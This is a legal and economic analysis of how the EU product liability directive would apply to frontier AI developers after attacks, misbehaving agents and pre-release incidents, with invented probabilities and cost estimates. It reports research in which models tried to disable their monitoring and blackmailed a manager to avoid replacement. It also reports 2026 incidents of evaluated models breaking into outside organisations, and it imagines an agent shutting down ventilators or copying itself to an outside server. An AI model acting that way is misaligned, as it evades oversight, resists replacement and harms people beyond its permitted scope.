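### The findings that would decide the attack scenario

In the attack scenario, the attackers used a commercially sold model, so the open-source exclusion does not apply. If the developer released it after 8 December 2026 and no presumption settles the case, the victims would need four findings in their favour. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is conditional on the victims having won on the rows above it.

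| Finding | What would decide it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A court may count criminal use when it assesses a defect | Recital 46 and the AI Act's duty to reduce risks | 70% |
| The model's help was the working of software | Recital 13 and *Krone* | 70% |
| The safeguards were weaker than people may expect | The developer's tests and rivals' safeguards | 50% |
| Adequate safeguards would probably have stopped the attack | The attackers' conversations and earlier failures | 50% |

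Multiplying these gives a 12% chance that the claims succeed, which is q in the formula for expected liability. The developer would owe 1.03 billion euros if it lost, so a safeguard that made the attack one percentage point less likely would save the developer about 1.2 million euros in expected compensation, before any discount for delay. Society would gain 147 million euros from the same safeguard.

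The first two findings are questions of law that the Court of Justice could settle for the whole Union. If it ruled for the victims on both, q would rise to 25% and the saving to 2.6 million euros. If it ruled against them on the information question, q could fall close to zero for nearly every attack in which a model only gave advice. Until the Court rules, developers have to rely on their lawyers' guesses about the outcome.

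The third finding is the one a developer can influence, because better safeguards make the model harder to call defective. They also make an attack less likely. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of the attack from 2% to 1% and q from 12% to 6%. The developer's expected bill would fall from 2.5 million to 0.6 million euros, a saving of 1.9 million. If q had stayed at 12%, the saving would have been only 1.2 million.

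## Is the developer liable when the model itself misbehaves?

If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's systems without anyone intending it, the developer has no criminal to blame. The EU's product liability directive addresses almost exactly this case. Under recital 32, a company whose design lets a product act in unforeseen ways "should remain liable" when the product hurts someone. The developer can still argue that existing scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, that it had not released the model, or that a customer set up the agent badly.

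### Behaviour that nobody designed

Article 7 requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects its safety. Recital 32 bases this on the legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A developer therefore cannot defend a destructive agent merely by showing that it never programmed the agent to destroy anything.

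The developer would gain little by replying that the recital concerns products that change after release, whereas the weights of a released language model usually stay fixed. If the weights have not changed, the model already had the dangerous tendency at release, so the developer cannot argue that the defect arose later. If the model has changed, Article 11 removes that defence for software within the manufacturer's control. Recital 19 treats a product as within that control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the developer of a hosted model always can.

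Andrea Parziale examines a similar problem in medicine, where an autonomous device seems safe at first but continues to learn and later gives flawed information that harms patients. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by seven law professors, argues that a defect that emerges through machine learning after release typically results from the design. The manufacturer can therefore still be liable.

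Not everything unexpected that a model does is a defect, however. The institute also points out that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, so damage caused by a program does not prove that the program was defective. An agent that books the wrong meeting room surprises its user but is not unsafe, while one that deletes medication records has probably fallen short of the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts will have to decide the cases in between.

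### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

Even if the model was defective, the developer can invoke the development risk defence in Article 11, but it must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company itself knew.

*The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies after it went on sale in Germany in 1957. The Commission's 1976 proposal would have made manufacturers pay for harm from dangers that nobody could have detected, but the European Parliament wanted to exempt them. The 1985 directive exempted them but allowed member states to remove the exemption.

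The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) settled how strict the test is. According to a case summary from BIICL, a London legal research institute, the Commission had complained that the test in British law was what a reasonable producer would have discovered by taking its industry's usual precautions. The court dismissed the complaint because no British court had applied the law that way. But it held that the most advanced knowledge counts, whatever the industry's habits, provided that the knowledge was accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had given research published only in Chinese in a regional Manchurian journal as an example of inaccessible knowledge. Izquierdo Grau observes that machine translation has made such excuses harder to sustain.

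For frontier models, the result may depend on how specifically a court describes the defect. Researchers have known for years that models sometimes act against their instructions. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) found that several models sometimes tried to disable the mechanism monitoring them when their goal conflicted with their developers' wishes. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where some blackmailed a manager or leaked documents when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. These findings defeat the defence if the defect is "a tendency to take harmful actions that nobody requested", but perhaps no test would have found "a tendency to disable ventilators when the night rota has a gap".

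Courts have faced the same choice with ordinary products. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found the crack, but the court rejected the defence because the industry knew such cracks occurred. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court also rejected the defence for blood infected with hepatitis C, although no test could then identify the infected bags. An Amsterdam court had accepted it in 1999 for blood infected with HIV. The German and English approach would leave a frontier developer little room for this defence, since the developer knows the general danger even if it cannot predict the particular failure.

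Izquierdo Grau reaches the same conclusion by arguing that unpredictability is a known risk of any product containing AI. He would in practice confine the defence to medicines and food. His detailed reasoning is less convincing for general-purpose models because it relies on self-driving cars, whose decisions he considers fairly predictable from fleet-wide data. He also inferred from the Commission's 2022 proposal that a manufacturer could not use the defence while it still controlled the product. The final text does not support this, because Article 11 only stops such a manufacturer from arguing that the defect arose later, and expressly allows the development risk defence to cover the period of control.

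Recital 52 refers to knowledge during the time the product was within the manufacturer's control, so the developer of a hosted model would have to keep up with research until the day of the accident. Article 11 mentions the time of release *or* the period of control, so a developer could argue that ignorance at release is enough to avoid liability, but the recital makes the stricter reading more likely.

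### Does the defence discourage safety research?

A developer that tests its own model may discover a defect that no outsider knows about, and can lose its defence as a result. It could argue that an unpublished result was not "accessible" knowledge, but a court would hardly accept that nobody could have discovered a defect that the company had discovered. Victims could also request the test results.

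Suppose a failure has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the developer 20 million euros in compensation. If the developer doesn't test, it has a 30% chance of proving that nobody could have found the defect, so its expected compensation is 140,000 euros. If it tests, finds the defect and does nothing, it loses that defence and the expected compensation rises to 200,000 euros. If it uses the result to halve the risk, the expected compensation falls to 100,000 euros.

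Leaving aside the cost of the test, the developer gains financially only if it can cut the risk by more than 30%, the chance that the defence would have succeeded. The penalty on research is therefore small where the defence is weak, as it probably is for the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers have already described. The penalty is larger for new dangers, so a developer that suspects an entirely new problem and doubts that it can fix it has a financial reason not to investigate it.

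Publishing the result also affects competitors, because they can no longer claim that the defect was undiscoverable. A developer with good safeguards might welcome this, but one whose own model has the same unsolved problem would give outsiders evidence against itself by publishing.

### States that remove the defence

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have stopped member states from removing the defence, but the Council, which represents their governments, restored that option. Article 18 lets states keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

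Finland has never allowed the defence, and its draft law of February 2026 leaves it out again, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's progress report, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 directive. Other states removed it only for certain products: Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body. Germany's draft bill keeps the defence except for genetic engineering, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

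None of these narrower exceptions covers AI, but the German one is a useful precedent because it denies the defence to a whole technology. To do the same for general-purpose AI models, a state would have to show that the measure was proportionate and served a public interest, such as public security or health. It would then have to wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion.

For now, the exceptions add little deterrence. Finland and Luxembourg together have about 1.4% of the EU's population. If a failure harmed people evenly across the Union and the developer proved its defence everywhere else, it would owe only about 1.4% of the compensation it would owe without the defence, assuming similar awards in each country.

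### Harm before release

A frontier model can do damage before anyone buys it, because developers train and test agents by letting them use software tools, sometimes with access to outside networks. Article 11 exempts a developer from liability if it neither placed the model on the EU market nor put it into service there. A developer that trains, tests and uses a model only in California therefore has a nearly complete defence, even if the model destroys data in Lyon. The victims could argue that an agent working inside a server in Lyon is in use there, but the more natural reading is that use takes place where the user is.

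The leading case on activity inside the EU is *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital prepared a defective fluid for flushing a donated kidney, which made the kidney unusable. The public authority that ran the hospital argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because it had made the fluid for its own hospitals. The Court of Justice rejected this argument. As the European Law Institute explains, the new directive adopts this result in its rules on products that a company makes for its own use.

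A developer whose Dublin office uses an unreleased agent for everyday work has therefore probably put it into service. Supplying a preview to selected European customers would usually count as placing it on the market. Safety testing is harder to classify, and a court could decide either way. A carmaker that drives a prototype on a public road, for example, is using the car for its business, but only to find out whether it is ready for use. During training, the developer has a stronger argument that it has not put the model into service, because the product is still unfinished.

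Liability is also unclear when a developer causes harm while testing a model that it already sells. If a kettle explodes in the factory's laboratory, the maker has not placed that kettle on the market, even if thousands of identical ones are in the shops. The developer could argue that its test copy was likewise a separate product. Victims would answer that a hosted model has no individual items, so releasing a version places it on the market for every use, including tests.

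Recital 49 exempts a manufacturer from liability if another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, which would cover stolen weights. The exemption would not cover an agent that copied itself to an outside server, because the agent would not be a "person", but a developer that had never released the model would not need it.

People harmed by an unreleased model would normally have to rely on national negligence law. *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (Noto La Diega and Bezerra, 2024) argues that fault is a poor basis for liability when language models behave unpredictably, and that even the easier proof in the proposed AI Liability Directive would not be enough. The EU has since withdrawn that proposal, so victims lack even that help. They could still win if the developer had been plainly careless, for example by connecting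 a test system to the internet by mistake.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees this as part of a wider mismatch between AI systems that operate across borders and liability rules that do not. The directive partly overcomes this mismatch for released models by making foreign manufacturers liable for products they sell in the Union. It does not do so for unreleased models, so a foreign developer's expected liability under the directive is close to zero until release. Delaying a release to test more carefully prolongs the period of low liability, although the delay may well be the safer choice.

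### The incidents of 2026

Models broke into the systems of real organisations during 2026. The directive does not apply to these incidents, which happened before 9 December, but they are test cases for its rules.

OpenAI found that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

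| Incident | Victim | Type of loss | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | Hugging Face, a company | Intrusion into business systems | Under evaluation |
| Anthropic's models, from April | Three organisations | Intrusion into their systems; code from one model ran on 15 systems | Under evaluation; one was an internal model |

If the directive had applied, none of these organisations could have claimed for its own losses, because only natural persons can. A private user of Hugging Face could have claimed if the agents had destroyed or corrupted her personal files. If they had only copied the files, she would have had no claim under the directive, because recital 20 leaves data leaks to data protection law. If one of the 15 systems in the Anthropic incident had been somebody's home computer, its owner could have claimed the cost of repairing any damage, perhaps a few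 hundred euros. Even these small claims would have faced the objection that the models were being tested, not supplied to a customer.

Claims would have been no easier after two other incidents, one involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the other involving Google's Gemini at three companies. The insurer and the companies cannot recover any of their own losses. Patients could have claimed only if they had been injured or had lost personal data, and Australian law would normally have governed their claims.

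The incidents may matter more as evidence in later cases. The reports about OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before December 2026, so the public knew that AI agents could attack outside organisations before any model covered by the directive reached the market. No developer can now credibly argue that this kind of behaviour was unknowable at the time.

### When a customer sets up the agent

In the agent scenario, the developer sold the agent, so the gap before release does not protect the developer. But if a hospital had connected the agent to its systems, or a software company had built the agent from the developer's model, the developer would blame that hospital or company for what happened.

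The developer might first claim that it provides a service, which the directive does not cover, rather than a product. The European Law Institute suggests asking who chose the software for the task, who decides when it runs, who gives it instructions and data, and who checks the results. If the hospital does all this, the agent is a product. If the developer ran the agent itself and delivered only a finished staff rota, it could be providing a service. Victims might then rely on *Veedfald* and sue the developer as the maker of software for its own use, but the institute warns that the Court of Justice may not extend that ruling to software closely interwoven with a service.

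Suppose the hospital bought a finished agent and carelessly gave it control of the intensive care network. Under Article 13, the hospital's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patients' families, provided that the agent was also defective. Extensive permissions alone do not explain why an agent would use them to shut down ventilators. But if the hospital had instructed the agent to turn off every device on a list that wrongly included ventilators, the agent might not be defective. The families would then have to sue the hospital under national law, because the directive would not make it liable for merely using somebody else's product, as the Court of Justice decided in *Dutrueux* (2011), where a defective heated mattress burned a patient during surgery.

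If a software company built the agent from the developer's model, the model is a component. Under Article 8, the developer is liable if its model was defective and made the whole product defective. It is not liable if it proves that the product's defect came from the software company's design or from instructions the company gave the developer. The design could be defective if, for example, a scheduling program had no limit on the commands it could send to medical devices. The families would reply that the developer knew its customers would connect the model to other systems, and Article 7 requires a court to consider the foreseeable effects of products used together.

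A hospital that built the agent with its own staff would be a manufacturer for its own use, like the Danish authority in *Veedfald*, and could be liable alongside the developer. Public funding would not exempt it, because recital 26 includes products made for publicly financed services.

If both companies are liable, Article 12 lets the families collect the full compensation from either one. Suppose they win 20 million euros, and the software company has assets of only 2 million. The developer may have to pay the full 20 million and can then recover at most 2 million, even if a court considers the software company mainly responsible. The directive lets small software makers agree with their business customers that the customers will not claim reimbursement from them. Frontier developers are too large to use this rule, so who finally pays depends on their contracts and national law.

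Joint liability gives the developer a reason to check who builds agents with its model and what permissions those agents receive. The software company has less reason to be careful if it expects the developer to pay most of the damages, although a contract can shift some of that cost back to the software company. The directive gives neither company a reason to worry about the hospital's own financial losses.

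A rough estimate of q, the chance that the claims succeed, depends on four findings in the agent scenario. The probabilities are again invented, and each applies only if the victims have won on the rows above it.

| Finding | What would decide it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour was a defect | Recital 32 and the presumption for obvious malfunctions | 80% |
| The defect lay in the model, not only in the customer's set-up | Permissions, instructions and logs | 70% |
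| The shutdown caused the deaths | Medical records | 70% |
| The development risk defence fails | Published research and the 2026 incidents | 90% |

Together these give a 35% chance, about three times the 12% estimated for the attack scenario. But the developer would owe only 20 million euros, so a safeguard that made the failure one percentage point less likely would save it about 70,000 euros, before any discount for delay. The corresponding saving in the attack scenario was 1.2 million euros.

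## Who would sue, where, and how long would it take?

The estimated chances of success, 12% in the attack scenario and 35% in the agent scenario, assume that every victim sues. Some would not, and the others might wait years for their money. Both lower the liability cost a frontier developer should expect.

### The record of the 1985 directive

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) counted 798 product liability claims in the EU's national courts between 2000 and 2016, an average of 47 a year. Claimants won about 60% of them. Of the 547 claims the evaluation sorted by product, 21% involved raw materials, 16% medicines, 15% vehicles and 12% machinery. Only one claim concerned lost data. A Bulgarian whose external hard disk had failed asked for about 800 euros, but he could not prove that the missing files had ever been on the disk.

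Of the rejected claims, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove a defect and 21% because the claimant could not link the defect to the damage. Only 4% failed because of the development risk defence, and another 4% because the claimant missed the three-year deadline. The new directive's presumptions of defect and causation therefore address the most common reasons for losing.

The count of 798 is certainly too low, because the lawyers who compiled it searched databases that differ from country to country, and the main French ones omit first-instance judgments. For the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), consultants made a new estimate from recent judgments in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. They assumed that the cases they found in the Austrian, French and German databases, mostly from higher courts, were about a tenth of the real number, then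 scaled the total up by population to get 209 to 452 court cases a year. Industry associations and lawyers told them that companies settle six or seven times as many claims out of court as go to court, which adds 1,255 to 3,165 a year. Nobody can check the settlement figure, because settlements are confidential.

Even the highest total, about 3,600 claims a year, is one for every 125,000 people in the EU. Bertolini takes the small number of cases as a sign that the old directive failed to compensate victims. The Commission suggests, more favourably, that producers fear the directive and prefer to settle. The figures don't show which interpretation is right, because nobody knows how many injuries defective products cause.

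The 60% success rate is a poor guide to whether a claim against a frontier developer would succeed. Lawyers mostly bring cases they expect to win, and no case in the sample is known to have involved anything like a frontier model.

### Sixteen years of litigation over breast implants

Until 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026) estimates that PIP had sold about half a million implants since 2001, while the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin estimates nearly a million. The newspaper also reported that about 30,000 Frenchwomen received the implants and more than 18,000 had them removed.

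PIP was insolvent, so the women turned to TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified the implants. It had inspected PIP 13 times without finding anything wrong. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each claimant about 3,000 euros as an advance on damages. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in July 2015, so 1,700 women technically had to repay the money, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

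In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, annulled the appeal ruling. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges should have asked whether PIP's accounts would have exposed the fraud. In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) found that they would have, because PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the award at 3,000 euros each for more than 13,000 women, about 39 million euros in total. The Paris appeal court reheard the annulled case and in May 2021 decided in favour of another 2,700 women, who had waited ten years, their lawyer told the Cyprus Mail (2021).

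Larger payments came later. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards averaging 16,555 euros to 13 women. The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023. The news agency EFE reported that on 29 January 2026 the Toulon court set final damages for 371 women, most of them British, at between 6,000 and 47,000 euros each. It also reported that their lawyer expected further rulings over the next two years, so some victims will have waited 18 years.

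The case probably overstates how long victims would wait for a developer to pay, because the women had to prove that a certifier had been careless, whereas a manufacturer is liable without fault. More than five years passed between the 2015 ruling and the judgment that replaced it. But the first case against a frontier developer would raise several unsettled questions of law. If the victims needed a year to prepare their claim, two years in each of three national courts, 18 months for a reference to the Court of Justice and another 18 months to have each person's damages calculated, the process would take ten years.

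### Suing together

Health insurers have the money and the records to sue on their own, as they did over the pacemakers. Individuals are more likely to need help, especially if each has lost little. The 2018 evaluation reports that in four out of five cases people did not claim because their damage was below the old threshold of 500 euros. The new directive has abolished the threshold, but few people will go to court over a 200-euro repair.

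Since June 2023, Directive (EU) 2020/1828 on representative actions has let consumer organisations and public bodies approved by a member state claim compensation for a whole group of victims. According to the Commission's impact assessment, this includes product liability claims. Member states decide whether victims must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out, but those who live in another member state must always opt in. The directive protects only consumers, which probably includes a passenger infected on her way to a holiday but may not include a nurse infected on duty.

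The share of victims who claim can matter more than the law on damages. In the variant of the agent scenario where 2 million home computers need repairs of 200 euros each, the developer would owe 400 million euros if every owner claimed, but 20 million if only 5% joined an action.

Litigation funders pay for cases in return for a share of the award, if national law permits it. Germany bars a consumer group from suing for compensation with a funder that would receive more than 10% of the award. Suppose a German group represented every victim in the attack scenario. The funder would receive 103 million euros if the victims won, but its expected share would be only 12 million at a 12% chance of winning. If the money came after ten years, and the funder could otherwise earn 10% a year, that would be worth about 5 million today. The funder would have to pay for ten years of lawyers and expert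 witnesses, and possibly the developer's legal costs if the victims lost. Few funders would accept such a case until the Court of Justice had settled the main legal questions in the victims' favour.

In the agent scenario, the funder's share would be worth only about 270,000 euros today. The 40 families might still sue individually, because each could win several hundred thousand euros. The Commission's consultants estimated lawyers' fees at 500 to 40,000 euros per court case, but they left out the cost of experts, which could be the largest expense in a dispute about how a model works.

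### How long victims have

Under Article 16, a victim has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The police might take some time to reveal that a model had helped in an attack, and the three years would not start until she could know this.

Article 17 adds an outer limit of ten years from the product's release, whatever the victim knows, unless she has already gone to court. A substantial modification starts a new period. The limit rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The old directive had no such extension, and the Commission's impact assessment cites complaints from people harmed by sodium valproate, a drug whose effects on later generations can appear after ten years.

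Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and poisoners use it in 2030. Victims who fall ill immediately and learn of the model's role that year must sue by 2033. Those who learn of it later have until 2037 at the latest. Someone whose cancer appears in 2045 could sue until 2048, and someone whose illness takes longer to appear could sue until 2052 at the latest.

The ten-year limit hardly affects hosted models, because developers usually withdraw them much sooner. It does affect downloaded models. A copy of the 2027 model might still work in 2038, but if an attacker first used it then, the victims would have no claim against its developer under the directive.

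### Reaching a developer in the United States

Claims against foreign companies have been rare. Only 21 of the 798 cases in the Commission's 2018 evaluation were cross-border, and practically none were over products from outside the EU. The evaluation suggests language barriers and unfamiliar procedures as possible reasons.

Victims could normally sue in the EU country where they were injured, rather than in California. Under Article 8, they could also sue the developer's importer or authorised representative in the Union. The 1985 directive already made importers liable, because the Commission thought consumers could hardly enforce a claim against a producer in a distant country.

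The directive defines the importer as whoever, from within the EU, places a non-EU product on the EU market. For a hosted model, which nobody physically ships into the EU, the best candidate is a European subsidiary that sells access in its own name. OpenAI's terms for consumers in the European Economic Area, for example, name its Irish company as the other party to the contract. The subsidiary might argue that it only handles contracts for a model its parent supplies. If a court agreed, victims would have to sue the authorised representative instead.

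Since August 2025, the AI Act has required frontier developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps technical documents and deals with the authorities. It probably also qualifies as an authorised representative under the product liability directive, which defines one as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for the manufacturer. However, the developer could appoint an independent firm with a small office. That firm might owe 1.03 billion euros after an attack and be able to pay almost none of it, so it would have good reason to demand a guarantee from the developer beforehand.

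A sales subsidiary might not hold much either. Suppose it collects 2 billion euros a year from European customers and passes 1.9 billion to its parent for the right to sell the model. Its revenue would exceed the award, but its assets might be a few hundred million euros. The victims should therefore sue the parent as well. Since member states enforce each other's judgments, the victims' lawyers could seize the parent's bank accounts and data centres anywhere in the Union, along with money the subsidiary owes it. A developer that wanted to keep selling in Europe would also have a strong reason to pay voluntarily.

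If the developer's European assets did not cover the judgment, the victims would need an American court to enforce it. No treaty obliges the United States to enforce EU judgments, but many states, including California, have adopted a uniform act that covers them. Under the act, courts enforce final foreign awards of money, including compensation for injuries but not fines or penalties, if the foreign court had jurisdiction and its procedure was fair. A court may still refuse if the judgment offends public policy, and after a misuse attack the developer might argue that making it pay for a model's answers violates free speech.

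Enforcing a European judgment in the United States can take ten years. In 2012 a French court ordered an American publisher that had copied photographs of Picasso's works to pay 2 million euros. The publisher objected that American copyright law would have allowed the copying. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022), a federal appeals court held that this was no reason to refuse enforcement in California.

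Victims could instead sue in the United States from the start, hoping for higher damages. But American courts often dismiss claims by foreigners who have an adequate court at home, and OpenAI is already trying to move the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada.

### What a ten-year wait does to the bill

A developer that owes 100 million euros in ten years and can earn 10% a year on its money needs to set aside only about 39 million today. The discount in the formula for expected liability is

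**d = 1 / (1 + i)ᵗ**

where i is the annual return and t the number of years between the harm and the payment. The years before the harm do not count, because they postpone society's loss as well.

| Annual return | Paid after 3 years | After 10 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The lower rows fit fast-growing companies whose investors expect high returns. At a 10% return, the 0.8 in the earlier invented example would hold only if payment came within a little over two years.

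National law can make up for part of the delay. German courts add simple interest from the day the developer receives the claim, at five percentage points above an official base rate. If the rate were 6% for eight of the ten years, the developer would pay 148 euros for every 100 it owed, and d would rise from 0.39 to 0.57. In France, interest on damages normally starts only with the judgment.

With a discount factor of 0.39, a safeguard that made the attack one percentage point less likely would save the developer about 480,000 euros instead of 1.2 million. In the agent scenario, the same reduction would save 27,000 euros instead of 70,000.

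A developer can also delay a case deliberately to save money. If it owed 1.03 billion euros, paying after ten years instead of three would save it about 375 million in today's money at a 10% return, or about 230 million if it also owed interest at the German rate. Either saving would cover the cost of many appeals. Victims are usually less able to wait, so the prospect of a long case also lowers the amount they will settle for.

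OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about one major model every 14 months. At that pace, a judgment that took ten years would concern a model about eight generations old. The court's findings about its safeguards would be of little use to engineers building the current model, and the managers who approved the release might have left long before. Rulings on points of law, such as whether a model's answer counts as information, would still matter, but the developer would have relied on its lawyers' guesses for about eight releases in the meantime.

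### Do markets charge for claims in advance?

A claim can affect a company's finances long before a court decides it, because investors, insurers and auditors estimate what the company will have to pay. This is the best reply to the argument that slow litigation weakens deterrence, and the fall in Boeing's share price after the 737 MAX crashes supports it.

Investors would account for the liability before the developer paid it, but that wouldn't make it larger. On the day after the attack, they should deduct the expected payment of about 48 million euros from the company's value (1.03 billion euros multiplied by a 12% chance of losing and a discount factor of 0.39). That is 0.01% of the value of a company worth 500 billion. The shares might fall much further, mainly because investors feared lost customers and new regulation.

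Auditors would react even less. Under international accounting rules, a company sets money aside for a claim only if the event has already happened, the company will more likely than not have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. It would therefore record nothing before the attack. Afterwards, with a 12% or 35% chance of losing, it would normally only disclose the claim in a note to its accounts.

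Of the three, only insurers routinely charge before any harm occurs. In its 2022 assessment, the Commission assumed that covering software and new types of damage would raise software developers' premiums for strict liability by 15%. It estimated that all such premiums in the EU total 333 to 667 million euros a year, with software accounting for a tenth, so the increase would cost the whole software industry 5 to 10 million euros a year. The estimate is based on ordinary past claims, so it includes almost nothing for catastrophes.

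In *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper for the think tank ECIPE, Bauer and Sisto opposed much of the reform and thought the Commission had underestimated its effect. They argued that insurers cannot reliably assess what general-purpose software might do, so many companies would find cover expensive or incomplete. They also complained that legislators had overlooked collective actions, and expected companies to settle rather than disclose trade secrets, which would mean claimants were paid sooner.

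If they are right, developers will respond to the directive years before the first judgment. But they predict that companies will respond by offering fewer products in Europe, not safer ones. A developer that kept its agent off the European market would protect European hospitals from the agent's failures. It would do much less to prevent an attack, because someone outside the EU could still use the model to plan an attack on a European target. The victims would have no claim under the directive, since the developer had never placed the model on the EU market.

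## Does having no cap matter when the harm exceeds the developer's means?

The directive does not cap what a frontier developer can owe, but a developer cannot pay more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it owes, so further harm would not increase what it pays. In the formula for expected liability, this happens when A, the assets victims can reach, is less than rH, the damages the law awards them.

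### Why the worst outcomes count too little

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Under strict liability, they take too little care because they treat any loss above their assets as equal to their assets.

Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing 1 trillion euros of harm, and its developer has 100 billion euros in assets that victims can claim. Suppose also that the law compensates the whole loss, the victims are sure to win and the developer pays at once. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 1 billion euros of expected loss but save the developer only 100 million, so the developer would refuse to buy it for 150 million.

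The developer has even less reason to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. An emergency shut-off that kept the damage to 300 billion euros would prevent 1.4 billion euros of expected loss. But the developer would owe more than it has with or without the shut-off, so the shut-off would save it nothing.

The limit also distorts the developer's priorities. Suppose the same model also had a 1% chance of causing a 50 billion euro loss. The expected loss would be 500 million euros, compared with 2 billion for the trillion-euro catastrophe. But the developer would expect to pay 500 million for the first and only 200 million for the second, so it would have a stronger financial incentive to prevent the smaller danger.

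Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, because a developer that installs the required safeguard owes nothing. Here, installing it would save the developer its full 200 million euros in expected liability, twice as much as under strict liability.

### What the largest developers could pay

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, because in November 2026 it became the first frontier developer to list its shares on a stock exchange.

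| Measure | Billion dollars | Can victims reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Market value after the first day of trading | 1,750 | Only indirectly |
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | 33.2 | Only what remains after costs |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | 131.7 | Yes |
| New money from the November share sales | 105.4 | Yes, if still unspent |

The cash figure comes from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* and the market value from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives the revenue and the number of shares Anthropic was selling. At 83 dollars each, those shares come to 79.4 billion dollars. Anthropic also planned to raise 26 billion from a private sale to chipmakers and other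 technology companies. If both sales closed as planned, they brought its cash to about 237 billion dollars, before fees and whatever it has spent since June.

Cash is the easiest asset to seize. Revenue is much less useful to victims because most of it goes on computing and salaries. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of 693 million dollars on 16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year. A company's market value is what investors would pay for a share of its future profits. It belongs to the shareholders, who are not liable for the company's debts, so victims can reach it only through the company. The company could sell new shares to pay them, or an insolvency court could give them the company itself. After the American asbestos maker Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, a trust for its victims came to own most of its shares.

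A disaster would shrink that value just when victims needed it. The share price of Tepco, which owns the Fukushima nuclear plant, fell by more than 90% within three months of the accident in March 2011. AI valuations are volatile even without an accident. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to 2 trillion dollars in early October. By mid-November, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares, they were discussing 1.2 to 1.3 trillion.

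Victims would also have to compete with the developer's other creditors. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed about 901 billion dollars to computing power and infrastructure, with 71 billion due within 12 months. Most of its cloud contracts cannot be cancelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose a developer with 200 billion euros became insolvent, owing 500 billion to victims and 300 billion to cloud companies for broken contracts. If all these creditors ranked equally, the victims would receive 125 billion and the cloud companies 75 billion.

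Less is known about OpenAI's means, because private American companies do not have to publish their accounts. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars and had told investors that its annualised revenue had reached 50 billion. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are in a stronger position because they have large profits from other businesses. In 2024 Alphabet made a net profit of about 100 billion dollars and Meta about 62 billion, so either could pay a very large judgment over several years, as BP did after its 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost it about 65 billion dollars.

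A reasonable range for A is therefore 100 billion to several hundred billion euros for the largest developers, and perhaps 1 billion for a small one. (Dollars and euros are close enough in value for this purpose.)

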